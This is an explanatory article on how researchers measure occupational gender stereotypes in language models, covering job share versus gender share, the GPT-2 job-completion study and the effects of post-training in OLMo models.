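# Occupational gender stereotypes in language models: how gendered job titles and job ranks affect what is measured

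## What is an occupational gender stereotype in a language model, and how is it measured?

An occupational gender stereotype in a language model is a tendency to link a job with one gender when the text gives no reason to. For example, a model writing a story about a nurse usually calls the nurse "she", but it is far more likely to use "he" for a carpenter. Researchers have measured these links since at least 2016, first in simple numerical representations of words and later in the text that models write. Their results depend a good deal on which job titles they count as the same job.

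Given the start of a sentence, a language model computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next, and it writes by using those probabilities to pick one word at a time. A link between a job and a gender is therefore a difference between two probabilities, such as the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" and after "She is a". In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018), the natural logarithms of those two probabilities are −9.72 and −9.77, which makes "doctor" about 5% more likely after "He is a". For "nurse", the figures are −8.99 and −8.97, which makes the word about 2% more likely after "She is a".

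These numbers come from the model's training text. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, looked up 220 jobs in a sample of the training text of OLMo, a model whose developers published all of its data. Only 28 of the jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and the trained model showed the same imbalance slightly more strongly. Lu and colleagues also found that the gender gap widened during training as the model's predictions improved. But counting words in the training text cannot replace measuring the model. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume.

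### Job share and gender share

Two fractions can express the link between a job and a gender. The job share, P(job | gender), is the fraction of the jobs a model gives to that gender that are this job. The gender share, P(gender | job), is the fraction of the model's mentions of this job that go to that gender.

The table below shows invented counts for a model that completes "The woman works as a" and "The man works as a" 100 times each. Each count is therefore also the percentage of that prompt's completions that name the job.

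| Job | "The woman works as a" | "The man works as a" | Gender share, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| teacher | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| cashier | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| plumber | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| all other jobs | 9 | 51 | 15% |

Nurse and plumber have equally skewed gender shares, since nine in ten nurses are women and nine in ten plumbers are men. Their job shares differ much more: over a third of the women are nurses, while fewer than a tenth of the men are plumbers. Teacher and cashier are close to balanced in the last column, but together with nurse they account for 90 of the women's 100 completions and only 40 of the men's. Gender shares alone don't show this concentration of women in three jobs.

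Gender share also depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher sends. If n is the number of prompts for each gender, then

P(woman | job) = n(woman) × P(job | woman) ÷ [n(woman) × P(job | woman) + n(man) × P(job | man)].

Doubling the prompts about women to 200 would not change any job share, but it would raise the female gender share of teachers from 60% to 75%. Most experiments therefore send equal numbers of prompts about women and men. Real workforces are not split exactly in half between women and men, so a comparison with them may need a correction.

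### Ways of measuring

One method is to give the model a prompt that specifies a gender and have it supply a job. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, had GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, complete "The woman works as a" and "The man works as a" 7,000 times each, and counted the job titles. A first name can also indicate the gender, as in *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), which has a model continue a sentence about what Lisa, Mary, Robert or Charles wants to become after a degree. Sampled completions yield both job share and gender share, because the model picks the jobs. They are also the most sensitive to the wording of job titles, since the model may answer "waitress", "server" or "head waiter", and the researcher has to decide how to treat each.

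Other researchers name the job and leave the gender open. Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put 45 jobs into 20 sentences such as "The cashier received compliments for [her/his] friendly demeanor" and had four models supply the pronoun. They also asked the models for lists of first names for people in each job. This method measures only the gender share within each job, not how often a model would assign women to that job if the choice of job were open. The format affected the results more than the choice of model did. For a job whose real workforce is half women, the trend lines for GPT-4o give about 38% female when the model fills in a blank and about 85% when it picks the likelier of two complete sentences. The instructions ruled out "they". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) counts "they" alongside "he" and "she" for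 40 jobs in 22 models, and reports that the models underuse it.

A third test uses a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. In "The mechanic called the receptionist because she was late", grammar does not settle who was late, so a model that keeps choosing the receptionist is relying on something else. WinoBias and Winogender, two public collections of sentences from 2018, test how models link pronouns to jobs. Newer models may have been trained on their sentences, so Döll and colleagues wrote their own. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) compared models' choices on ambiguous sentences with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems and with official US employment figures. The choices followed the ratings more closely. This kind of test measures a preference between two jobs in one sentence, which cannot be converted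 into either of the two shares without further assumptions.

Asking a model to write stories comes closer to ordinary use. *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria* (2024) gives a model a profession and asks for a 30-word anecdote about the person, which allows stories with no gender in them. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked for narratives of up to 300 words about workers in 15 jobs. The prompts stated the worker's gender for half of the stories and left it open for the rest. Of the stories with a stated gender, 15.9% were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, so counting pronouns would have failed. The study instead used a second language model to label the gender in each story, and its labels matched the stated gender 90.5% of the time.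 A shorter variant asks for a profile of a worker instead of a story. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) collected more than 1.5 million such profiles for 41 jobs.

The last method examines how a program represents words internally, rather than what it writes. A word embedding gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers, such that words with similar uses lie close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues took an embedding with 300 numbers per word, built from Google News articles, and subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". A job word's position along the resulting direction measures how female or male the word is. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay furthest towards "she", and maestro and skipper lay furthest towards "he". Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared the distances from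 job words to female and male words with women's actual presence in each job. The workforce figures accounted for about 46% of the variation in those distances, but they no longer made a significant contribution once Garg and colleagues added people's ratings of how stereotypical each job is. Like Kotek and colleagues' result with ambiguous pronouns, this suggests that what models learn is closer to common beliefs about jobs than to employment statistics.

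In modern language models, a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) identifies a gender direction in four open models and shows that a first name's vector moves towards the female end when the sentence mentions a nurse. The names' positions along this direction correlated only weakly with the jobs the models predicted for people with those names. So although vectors are fair evidence of what a model has stored, they are rather weak evidence of what it will write.

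### Gendered by definition, gendered by association

Some job titles are gendered by definition and others only by association. "Waitress" means a woman who waits on tables, while "nurse" fits a man as well as a woman and leans female only because of the words that tend to surround it in text. Bolukbasi and colleagues built their 2016 method on this distinction. Using dictionary definitions, they picked out 218 gender-specific words from a vocabulary of 26,377 and treated the rest as neutral. They then removed the gender component from the neutral words alone, so that "nurse" lay equally far from "he" and "she", while words such as "businesswoman" kept their gender. They acknowledged that the choice of words was subjective.

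The distinction is hard to maintain, even in their own paper. They left "businesswoman" out of their ranking of the most female jobs because its spelling indicates gender. But a second ranking, which places jobs between "softball" and "football" to detect indirect associations, includes both "waitress" and "businessman".

Gendered job titles such as "waitress" and neutral ones such as "nurse" provide different evidence of stereotyping. When a model completes "The woman works as a" with "nurse", it has chosen a job whose English title is the same for men and women. When it writes "waitress", it has both put the woman in a restaurant job and used the ordinary English word for a woman in that job. Only the choice of job is a stereotype about work, and a count of the word "waitress" cannot separate it from the choice of a gendered title.

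A gendered form is a job title that specifies the worker's gender, such as "waitress", "salesman" or the German "Autorin" (a female author). A neutral form is a title for the same job that doesn't specify gender, such as "server" or "salesperson". Some titles can be either. "Actor" can mean a man who acts or anyone who acts. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite it as a word that people associate by default with the dominant group, with "actress" as the marked exception. Lu and colleagues list "actor" and "actress" as a pair, like "he" and "she". Researchers must decide whether to count words like "actor" and "waiter" as gendered or neutral.

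Job titles also differ in rank. The base occupation is the job without a rank, such as professor or chef, and a ranked title adds one, such as assistant professor or sous chef. Merging means counting two or more titles as one job before computing any statistic. A researcher can merge titles across gender (waitress with waiter), rank (assistant professor with professor), both or neither, and each choice will give different job shares and gender shares from the same model output. Kirk and colleagues, for example, merged nurse practitioner into nurse but kept waitress separate from waiter and assistant professor separate from professor.

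### Two standards of comparison

Whether a gender share of 90% counts as a stereotype depends on the standard it is compared with. Under one standard, the model should match the labour baseline, which is the real percentage of women in each job. Researchers usually take this from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Under the other, the model should assign each job to women and men equally often. In the figures that Döll and colleagues use, 2.2% of US plumbers are women. A model that writes "she" for 2 plumbers in 100 meets the first standard almost perfectly but almost completely fails the second. A model that writes "she" for 50 in 100 meets the second but is far from the first. The two standards agree only on jobs that are already balanced, such as bartender, where 50.8% of workers are women.

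Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, gave older models a normative score and a descriptive score. The normative score is the percentage of jobs for which a model gives each gender between 45% and 55%. The descriptive score is the percentage for which the model's output matches national statistics on whether the job is mostly female, mostly male or balanced. Against US data, RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, had a descriptive score of 42.81% and a normative score of 0.31%.

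That descriptive score overstates how well the model matches the labour statistics. All 42.81 points came from jobs that are mostly female in the statistics, and none from mostly male or balanced ones. Together with the near-zero normative score, this implies that RoBERTa linked almost every job with women and was right only where most workers are women. The large version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 48.88 and got some mostly male jobs right, but these supplied only about 7 of its points. Agreement with labour statistics therefore needs checking for both mostly female and mostly male jobs before it counts as a match.

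Whether a model comes closer to an equal gender split or to the workforce's actual split can also depend on the task. Döll and colleagues measured the average distance from each. Lists of first names came nearest to an equal split in all four models, while sentence completion came nearest to the workforce for GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2.

Researchers disagree about what standard a model should meet. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended erring on the side of neutrality, since a program that reproduces a skew may also amplify it. Kirk and colleagues held that models should at least not worsen existing segregation, and left open whether they should reflect or correct it. Gadhia and colleagues use BLS figures as a reference point but say the figures are not a target, so the comparison does not imply that a model should copy the labour market.

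A researcher's standard of comparison has to match the fraction being measured. The percentage of nurses who are women is a baseline for gender share, while the percentage of working women who are nurses is a baseline for job share. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, as GPT-2 did. Kirk and colleagues found that its gender shares were close to those of the US workforce for most jobs, but that it concentrated women in far fewer jobs than they actually hold.

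## What did the large GPT-2 study find, and how did it count job titles?

Kirk and colleagues studied GPT-2 in 2021, when it was the most downloaded text-generating model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They used the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and kept the default settings to measure what an ordinary user would get. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and its results are now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers stated their counting rule and published enough figures for others to check their conclusions.

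### From prompt to job count

The study collected 396,000 completions from GPT-2. About half came from the template "The [X][Y] works as a ...", where Y is "man" or "woman". X is blank in the two base prompts and otherwise gives an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political leaning, as in "The Hispanic woman works as a". GPT-2 completed each of the 28 prompts made from this template 7,000 times. Another 200 prompts began with a popular first name, as in "Karima works as a", and GPT-2 completed each of these 1,000 times.

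Two details of this set-up limited which jobs appeared. By default, GPT-2 picks each word from only the 50 most likely candidates, so a job whose first word ranks below 50th never appears. The template also ends in "a", which makes titles that begin with a vowel, such as "engineer", "actress" and "assistant professor", less likely. The common jobs in the results include "software engineer" but not "engineer" alone.

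Kirk and colleagues then used Stanford CoreNLP, a program that labels items such as names, places and job titles in text, to find the job in each sentence. They dropped the sentences in which it found no title, which were 10.6% of those from the identity template and 19.6% of those with first names. Some of the dropped sentences did contain a job, such as "maintenance man", which is a gendered form. The losses were about equal for women and men, so they probably did not create the gender differences described below. A sentence with two titles, such as "The woman works as a waitress and a maid", counted once for each.

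Kirk and colleagues merged job titles they considered duplicates, such as nurse and nurse practitioner. They counted titles as separate jobs if they had "inherent hierarchies", such as assistant professor and professor, or "implicit gender associations", such as salesman and salesperson or waitress and waiter. The rule is not entirely consistent, since a nurse practitioner is a nurse with advanced training and could also count as a ranked title.

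For the job-by-job results, Kirk and colleagues also dropped any title that appeared in fewer than 0.25% of completions, which is 35 mentions across the two base prompts combined. The remaining 52 titles covered 81% of the completions. Of these, they class only salesman, waiter and waitress as gendered jobs. Professor and assistant professor were counted separately, so each needed 35 mentions to be included, and neither is on the list.

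Finally, they fitted a logistic regression for each common job. This is a statistical model of how the odds of an outcome change with several factors:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × Woman + Σ γ(c) × Category(c) + Σ δ(c) × Category(c) × Woman

Here p is the probability that a completion names the job. The first term, β₀, is the baseline for the prompt "The man works as a", and β₁ is the change when "woman" replaces "man". Each γ is the change for a category such as Hispanic, and each δ is any further change for women in that category.

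Across 262 regressions, the term for women was statistically significant in 59% to 71% of cases, depending on whether the categories were political, religious, sexual or ethnic. The δ terms were significant less often, in 16% to 38% of cases. Adding the term for women raised the pseudo-R², a measure of how well the regression fits, by about 3.3 percentage points on average, and adding the δ terms raised it by only another 0.4 points. Gender made a detectable difference to most jobs, but knowing it only slightly improved the prediction of any single completion.

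### Women in fewer jobs

Occupational clustering is the concentration of a group's workers in a small number of jobs. In GPT-2's completions of the base prompts, Kirk and colleagues found that 8 jobs accounted for half of the women and 16 for half of the men. Reaching 90% took 43 jobs for women and 66 for men.

They also summarised each distribution with a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often apply to incomes. If a list has n jobs, ordered from rarest to commonest, and x(i) is the number of mentions of the i-th job, then

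G = Σ (2i − n − 1) × x(i) ÷ [n × Σ x(i)].

Suppose a model mentions four jobs 1, 1, 1 and 7 times. The weights (2i − n − 1) are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the numerator is 18, the denominator is 4 × 10 = 40, and G is 0.45. Equal counts would give 0. If all ten mentions went to one job, G would be 0.75, and this maximum approaches 1 as the list of jobs gets longer.

GPT-2's coefficients were 0.951 for women and 0.933 for men. They ranged from 0.951 to 0.958 for women and from 0.929 to 0.942 for men when the prompt also included an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political leaning. Every figure for women was therefore higher than every figure for men. The gap looks small next to the difference between 8 jobs and 16 because long lists of rare titles push the coefficient up for both genders. In the four-job example, adding four jobs with no mentions would raise G from 0.45 to 0.73.

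The top of each list is easier to interpret. The table shows the five most common jobs for each gender in GPT-2's completions and in the 2019 US workforce, each as a percentage of that gender's total.

| Rank | GPT-2, women | US workforce, women | GPT-2, men | US workforce, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waitress, 14% | teacher, 4% | security guard, 8% | manager, 4% |
| 2 | nurse, 11% | nurse, 4% | manager, 5% | truck driver, 4% |
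| 3 | maid, 6% | secretary or assistant, 3% | waiter, 4% | construction labourer, 2% |
| 4 | receptionist, 5% | cashier, 3% | janitor, 4% | retail sales supervisor, 2% |
| 5 | teacher, 5% | manager, 3% | mechanic, 3% | labourer or material mover, 2% |
| Total | 41% | 17% | 24% | 14% |

GPT-2 exaggerated how much both genders cluster in a few jobs, but more so for women. The share of women in their top five jobs was 2.4 times the real figure, compared with 1.7 times for men. The ratio for men uses a real figure of 14%, the sum of the five jobs for US men in the paper's table. The paper's main text gives 10% instead, which would make the ratio for men 2.4 as well.

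Real workers are also concentrated in certain occupations, women more so than men. Kirk and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 44.4% of employed US women work in the 20 most common occupations for women, while 34.8% of employed men work in the 20 most common for men. GPT-2's output showed the same pattern but exaggerated it.

The most common job for women, waitress, is a gendered form, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledged may partly explain its strong link with women. Merging it with waiter would change the job's gender share far more than its rank on the women's list. Even without waitress, the women's completions are clustered in a few jobs. Nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher make up 27% of them, more than the men's top five jobs combined.

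### Gender shares close to the workforce

Kirk and colleagues also compared GPT-2's percentage of women in each job with US labour statistics. They took the model's 50 most frequent titles and found a matching official category for 44 of them. Women made up 47% of US workers, but half of the prompts were about women, so the researchers scaled the model's figures to correct for the difference.

The results followed familiar stereotypes. In GPT-2's output, more than 90% of software engineers were men and more than 90% of prostitutes were women. Only writer, reporter and sales representative were close to balanced. Nurse, maid and babysitter were all more heavily female than waitress, even though waitress is a gendered title, so GPT-2 must sometimes have written that a man worked as a waitress.

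The study measured agreement with the workforce using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. For each pair of jobs, GPT-2 and the labour statistics can agree or disagree on which has more women. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. GPT-2 scored 0.628, so if there were no ties, about 81% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

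Kirk and colleagues describe most of the predictions as close to the real figures. This is fair for the ranking, which is easier to get right, but somewhat generous for the percentages. The mean squared error was 0.0238 on a scale where 1 is 100%, so the typical error was about 15 percentage points.

In jobs where fewer than a quarter of US workers are women, GPT-2's percentage of women was on average 8.7 points higher than the real one. In jobs where more than three quarters are women, it was on average 6.5 points lower. For example, the percentage was too high for mechanics, carpenters and police officers, and too low for secretaries, maids and nurses. Kirk and colleagues called this a pull towards gender parity. There were exceptions, such as bus drivers, where the percentage was too low, and social workers, where it was too high.

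One explanation they offer is that people write more about exceptions, such as men who work as nurses. But noisy estimates would tend towards the middle somewhat anyway. If only 2% of the workers in a job are women, a model has little room to guess too low, so most of its errors will be overestimates.

The correction for workforce size may also have contributed. The published formula multiplies women's share of a job by 0.94 (47% divided by 50%). If Kirk and colleagues did not then rescale the two genders' shares to add up to 100%, a job that GPT-2 assigned only to women would come out as 94% female. That alone would account for most of the 6.5-point shortfall of women in the most female jobs. It could not explain the 8.7-point excess of women in male jobs, because the multiplication lowers women's share there too. The evidence for a pull towards parity is therefore stronger for male jobs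 than for female ones.

The match for particular ethnic groups should be read with similar caution. Asian women had the smallest mean squared error of the four groups, 0.0004, but also the lowest tau, 0.428. They make up about 3% of all workers in the correction, so even a poor prediction for them produces a small error.

### How both results can be true

A model can be close to the workforce on gender share and still crowd women into a few jobs, because gender share leaves out how often the model names each job. The two fractions are related as follows:

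P(job | woman) = P(woman | job) × P(job) ÷ P(woman).

P(job) is the job's share of all completions, for women and men together. If nurses appear three times too often in a model's completions but the right percentage of them are women, the model's gender share for nurses is correct, but its job share for women is three times too high.

The invented figures below show this for a workforce of 1,000 women and 1,000 men and a model that describes the same number of each.

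| Job | Workforce: women | Workforce: men | Model: women | Model: men | Gender share, women (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 45 | 5 | 135 | 15 | 90% |
| receptionist | 18 | 2 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| mechanic | 2 | 18 | 3 | 27 | 10% |

In all three jobs, the model's output has exactly the same gender share as the workforce. Yet nurses and receptionists make up 6.3% of the women in the workforce and 20.7% of the women in the model's output. Nine in ten of the extra nurses and receptionists are women.

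GPT-2 gave 11% of women the job of nurse, compared with about 4% in the US workforce, even though women made up a smaller share of its nurses than of real nurses. Kendall's tau does not capture this overuse of nursing, because it counts every job equally, however often the model names it. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the bias lay more in how often GPT-2 gave women the same few jobs than in which jobs it linked with women.

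*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) asked five models from the Llama family to suggest jobs for an out-of-work friend, varied the friend's pronouns, and sorted the suggestions into 22 broad categories. Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with further training in Basque, spread its suggestions fairly evenly over the categories, but the gender split within them was very uneven. Llama 3 Instruct kept nearly the same gender split in every category, although some categories were much larger than others.

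### Does the narrower range for women hold up?

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with XLNet, then the second most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face. Six jobs covered half of the women and nine covered half of the men. The top five jobs made up 54% of women's completions and 32% of men's, and maid alone made up 27% of women's. The Gini coefficients were 0.899 for women and 0.825 for men. As with GPT-2, women were concentrated in fewer jobs than men, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one model. But XLNet often produced empty completions, so its figures rest on a smaller and possibly less typical part of its output.

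The XLNet results also show why Gini coefficients are a poor way to compare models. Half of the men in XLNet's output fall into 9 jobs, compared with 16 for GPT-2, yet XLNet's coefficient for men is lower than GPT-2's 0.933, which suggests less concentration. The likely reason is that XLNet produced fewer distinct rare titles.

The first-name prompts weaken the finding more. When the prompt gave a name instead of "the woman" or "the man", GPT-2's most common jobs for both genders were jobs such as writer, consultant, journalist and lawyer. Waitress was not in the top five for women's names from any of the five world regions. The percentages that Kirk and colleagues list for the top five jobs add up to 29% to 31% of the completions for women's names, depending on the region, and 33% to 35% for men's, so the completions for men's names were, if anything, slightly more concentrated.

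GPT-2 may have been bad at inferring gender from names, many of which are rare in English text. But the phrase "the woman" may also have affected the results. GPT-2 made 4% of Buddhist men monks, which Kirk and colleagues estimate would require more than 70 monks at every Buddhist centre in the US. They suggest that writers call someone "a Buddhist man" mainly when his religion is relevant. Similarly, a writer may be more likely to give a lawyer's name than to call her "the woman". This would help explain why "the man" also led to security guards and janitors, while men's names led to consultants. GPT-2 gave women a narrow range of jobs when the prompt identified them only by gender, but this finding may not extend to women with names.

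In an appendix on sampling settings, Kirk and colleagues generated 1,000 sentences for each gender at several values of top-k, the number of candidate words GPT-2 may choose from, and temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely ones. At the default values, women received 250 distinct titles and men 228. It took 97 jobs to cover 95% of the women and 82 to cover 95% of the men. By these measures the women had the wider range, which seems at first to contradict the main result.

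This is weak evidence against clustering. The number of distinct titles depends mostly on rare jobs, many of which might appear only once in 1,000 sentences, and is a poor measure of how many women are waitresses or nurses. In the same sample, the top five jobs still covered more of the women (20.5%) than of the men (17.3%). Which gender receives more distinct titles also depends on the settings. With 10 candidate words, women received 30 distinct titles and men 51, while with 100 the counts were almost equal.

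The appendix also contains errors. At the default temperature, a chart next to the table shows 102 jobs for men and 95 for women, but the table shows more jobs for women than for men. With 10 candidate words, the table shows 11 jobs covering 95% of the women but the top five covering only 4.3%, which is impossible because the five most common of those 11 jobs must cover at least 43%. The main result, which uses seven times as many completions per prompt, is more reliable.

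Counts of distinct titles also rise when a job has two gendered forms. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found that pairs such as "limpiador" and "limpiadora" (a male and a female cleaner) inflated the number of distinct titles in Spanish and German. Such pairs were rare in the English output, so they are unlikely to explain much of GPT-2's total.

### Later models

Newer models do not always give women the narrower range of jobs. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) had four models write profiles of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2% of the men engineers and divided the women more evenly among several jobs, the reverse of GPT-2's pattern. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5, invent 10,000 people each and let them choose each person's gender. Non-binary people, whom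 the GPT-2 study left out, had the narrowest range of jobs.

Newer models don't show GPT-2's pull towards an even gender split either. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, four newer models gave nearly all of the 41 jobs a more lopsided gender split than the US workforce has. Several newer models also write about more women overall. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that ten models over-represent women in stories about 106 occupations. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3, before any post-training, gave a higher percentage of women than the BLS reports for nearly all of 84 occupations.

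## Do recent models still stereotype jobs named in neutral words?

Recent models still link neutrally named jobs with one gender, though not always the same gender as GPT-2 did. Many now write about more women than men, even in jobs that mostly men do. But when jobs are ranked by their share of women, the order stays roughly the same. A model that writes most doctors as women usually writes an even larger share of nurses as women, and it still writes almost all carpenters as men.

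It helps to separate a model's level, which is the percentage of women it gives across all jobs, from its ordering, which is the ranking of those jobs from most female to most male. Suppose a model's nurses go from 80% to 95% women and its mechanics from 5% to 15%. The level has risen, but the ordering is the same, and the model's nurses are still far more likely to be women than its mechanics.

Most of the evidence comes from studies in which the researcher names the job and the model supplies the person's gender. The model cannot answer "waitress", so gendered titles can affect the results only if the researcher uses them. Gadhia and colleagues used only neutral titles, such as artist, carpenter and secretary. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did the same in the English version of *Beyond Surface Cues*, which lists "salesperson" rather than "salesman". Their French translations do not avoid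 the problem, because French job nouns often carry a gender. The titles that *Generating the Modal Worker* discusses, such as chef, chemist and truck driver, are also neutral.

### More women in nearly the same order

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta by asking them to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. The prompt asked for the main character's full name and did not mention gender. A program inferred the character's gender from the name and agreed with manual labels for 98.77% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

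Women were the main characters in about 65% to more than 80% of the stories, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the occupations, while men did so in only five. For every model, the median occupation had fewer than 20% men, compared with 47.3% in the US workforce. Even occupations that people rate as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer, often had mostly female characters.

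The models' ordering of jobs by share of women was much more conventional. Kendall's tau between their rankings and the US workforce's ranged from 0.34 to 0.66, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 0.53. These scores are not far from GPT-2's 0.628, although the prompts and job lists differ. All ten models agreed better with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, with tau between 0.46 and 0.74. Tau compares only the order of the jobs, so a model can add women to every job without changing its score.

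The researchers suspected that post-training had increased the share of women. To check, they ran the same prompt on GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which had no post-training, and 82% of its main characters were men. This fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL is also older and smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text. A better test compares versions of one model before and after post-training.

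### What post-training changes

The OLMo models make this comparison possible because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each training stage. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers to instructions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. OLMo 3, the newer family, adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check.

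Thaler and colleagues studied the first OLMo, with 7 billion parameters. They looked up 220 occupations in its training text and collected more than 3 million responses from the base model, the SFT version and the Instruct version, which was trained with both SFT and DPO. The prompts were neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", along with flattering and unflattering variants.

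Their main score is how far an occupation's gender split is from 50/50, averaged over occupations. An occupation with 85% men and one with 85% women would both score 35 percentage points. The average was 25 points in the training text, 35 in the base model, 21 after SFT and 25 in the Instruct version. The training text and the Instruct version have the same average even though the text under-represents women in most occupations and the Instruct version over-represents them.

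The changes varied by type of work. In construction, the average distance from an equal split fell from 43 points in the base model to 23 in the Instruct version, but in healthcare support it rose from 2 to 37. Post-training raised the percentage of women in jobs that were already balanced or mostly female, as well as in mostly male ones. Manual jobs gained the fewest women, while science and engineering gained many. Overall, the percentage of women rose and the ranking of jobs by that percentage partly changed. The percentages in the post-trained models correlated only weakly to moderately with those in the training text.

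Gadhia and colleagues repeated the exercise on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose four published stages are base, SFT, DPO and RLVR. They wrote 30 prompts without a stated gender, covering 15 occupations with and without a university education. They ran each prompt 20 times per stage at each of four temperatures, which produced 9,600 stories. They generated another 9,600 with the gender stated, for a total of 19,200.

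They estimated the effect of each stage with a logistic regression:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α₀ + α(stage) + α(job) + α(university) + α(temperature) × temperature

The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT as in the base model, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. These odds are p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability that the character is a woman, leaving out stories with no identifiable gender. A job with 75% women has odds of 3.

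How much these multipliers change the percentage of women depends on the job's starting percentage. The table applies them to three invented starting percentages.

| Women in the base model | After SFT (odds × 2.31) | After DPO (odds × 2.77) | After RLVR (odds × 3.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 60.6% | 64.9% | 67.7% |
| 90% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.6% |

A job in the middle switches from mostly male to mostly female, but a job that starts at 2% women stays almost entirely male. Post-training can therefore add many women overall while barely changing the most male jobs.

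The differences between jobs were far larger than those between stages. Relative to artists, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries and 7.40 times as high for nurses, but only 0.23 times as high for engineers, 0.016 times for mechanics and 0.006 times for carpenters. The percentages for individual jobs suggest that this ordering survived post-training, since the male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters after every stage. The odds ratios can't show this because the regression assumes that each stage multiplies the odds equally for every job.

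It is less certain how much of the rise in women comes from post-training itself. A base model cannot follow instructions reliably, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it a different prompt, a first-person passage ending in the start of a story. The step from base to SFT therefore changed both the training and the wording. Wording can matter a lot, since specifying a university education doubled the odds of a woman, nearly as large an effect as SFT. Thaler and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because they gave unfinished statements to the base model and questions to the later versions.

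The later stages of OLMo 3 did share a prompt, but the evidence that the share of women rose steadily from one stage to the next is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for the three odds ratios are 1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62, all well above 1, so the post-trained versions clearly gave more women than the base model did. But the intervals overlap too much to establish that RLVR increased the share of women beyond the increase from SFT.

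The SFT data contains no obvious cause. Gadhia and colleagues counted about 2.24 million male words and 2.41 million female ones, a female surplus of 7.7%, leaving out compounds such as "fireman" and "businesswoman". A surplus this small is unlikely to explain a more than twofold rise in the odds of a woman. For most of the 15 occupations, the workers mentioned in the data were more often men, which should have pushed the model the other way.

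Thaler and colleagues found a similar puzzle in the first OLMo. Its SFT data was more balanced than the original training text, but 61% of the associations were still male. In the DPO data, the preferred answers had a smaller male skew (12.8%) than the rejected ones (20.4%). They suggest that training the model away from the rejected answers increased its share of women. This is plausible, because DPO teaches a model the difference between two sets of answers and can push it beyond the average of either. But DPO can't explain the women who had already appeared after SFT.

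Post-training is probably not the only source of the extra women. The first OLMo's base model under-represented women, but OLMo 3's base model over-represented them before post-training. The two studies used different prompts, and Gadhia and colleagues' prompt listed gender among the details to fill in, so the difference may partly reflect the prompts' wording. If the difference is real, something in the newer training text has changed as well.

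Post-training increased the number of women in OLMo 3's stories, but when the prompt stated a gender, it widened the range of stories about men much more than about women. In the base model, stories about women varied slightly more in content than stories about men. Post-training increased the variation in stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. Variation in stories about women rose by 0.27 after SFT and was not significantly higher than in the base model after DPO or RLVR.

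### One gender for almost every worker

A model's average can also hide how rarely it varies gender within a job. *Generating the Modal Worker* had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write profiles of workers in 41 occupations, including each worker's gender. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers and Gemini for 89%.

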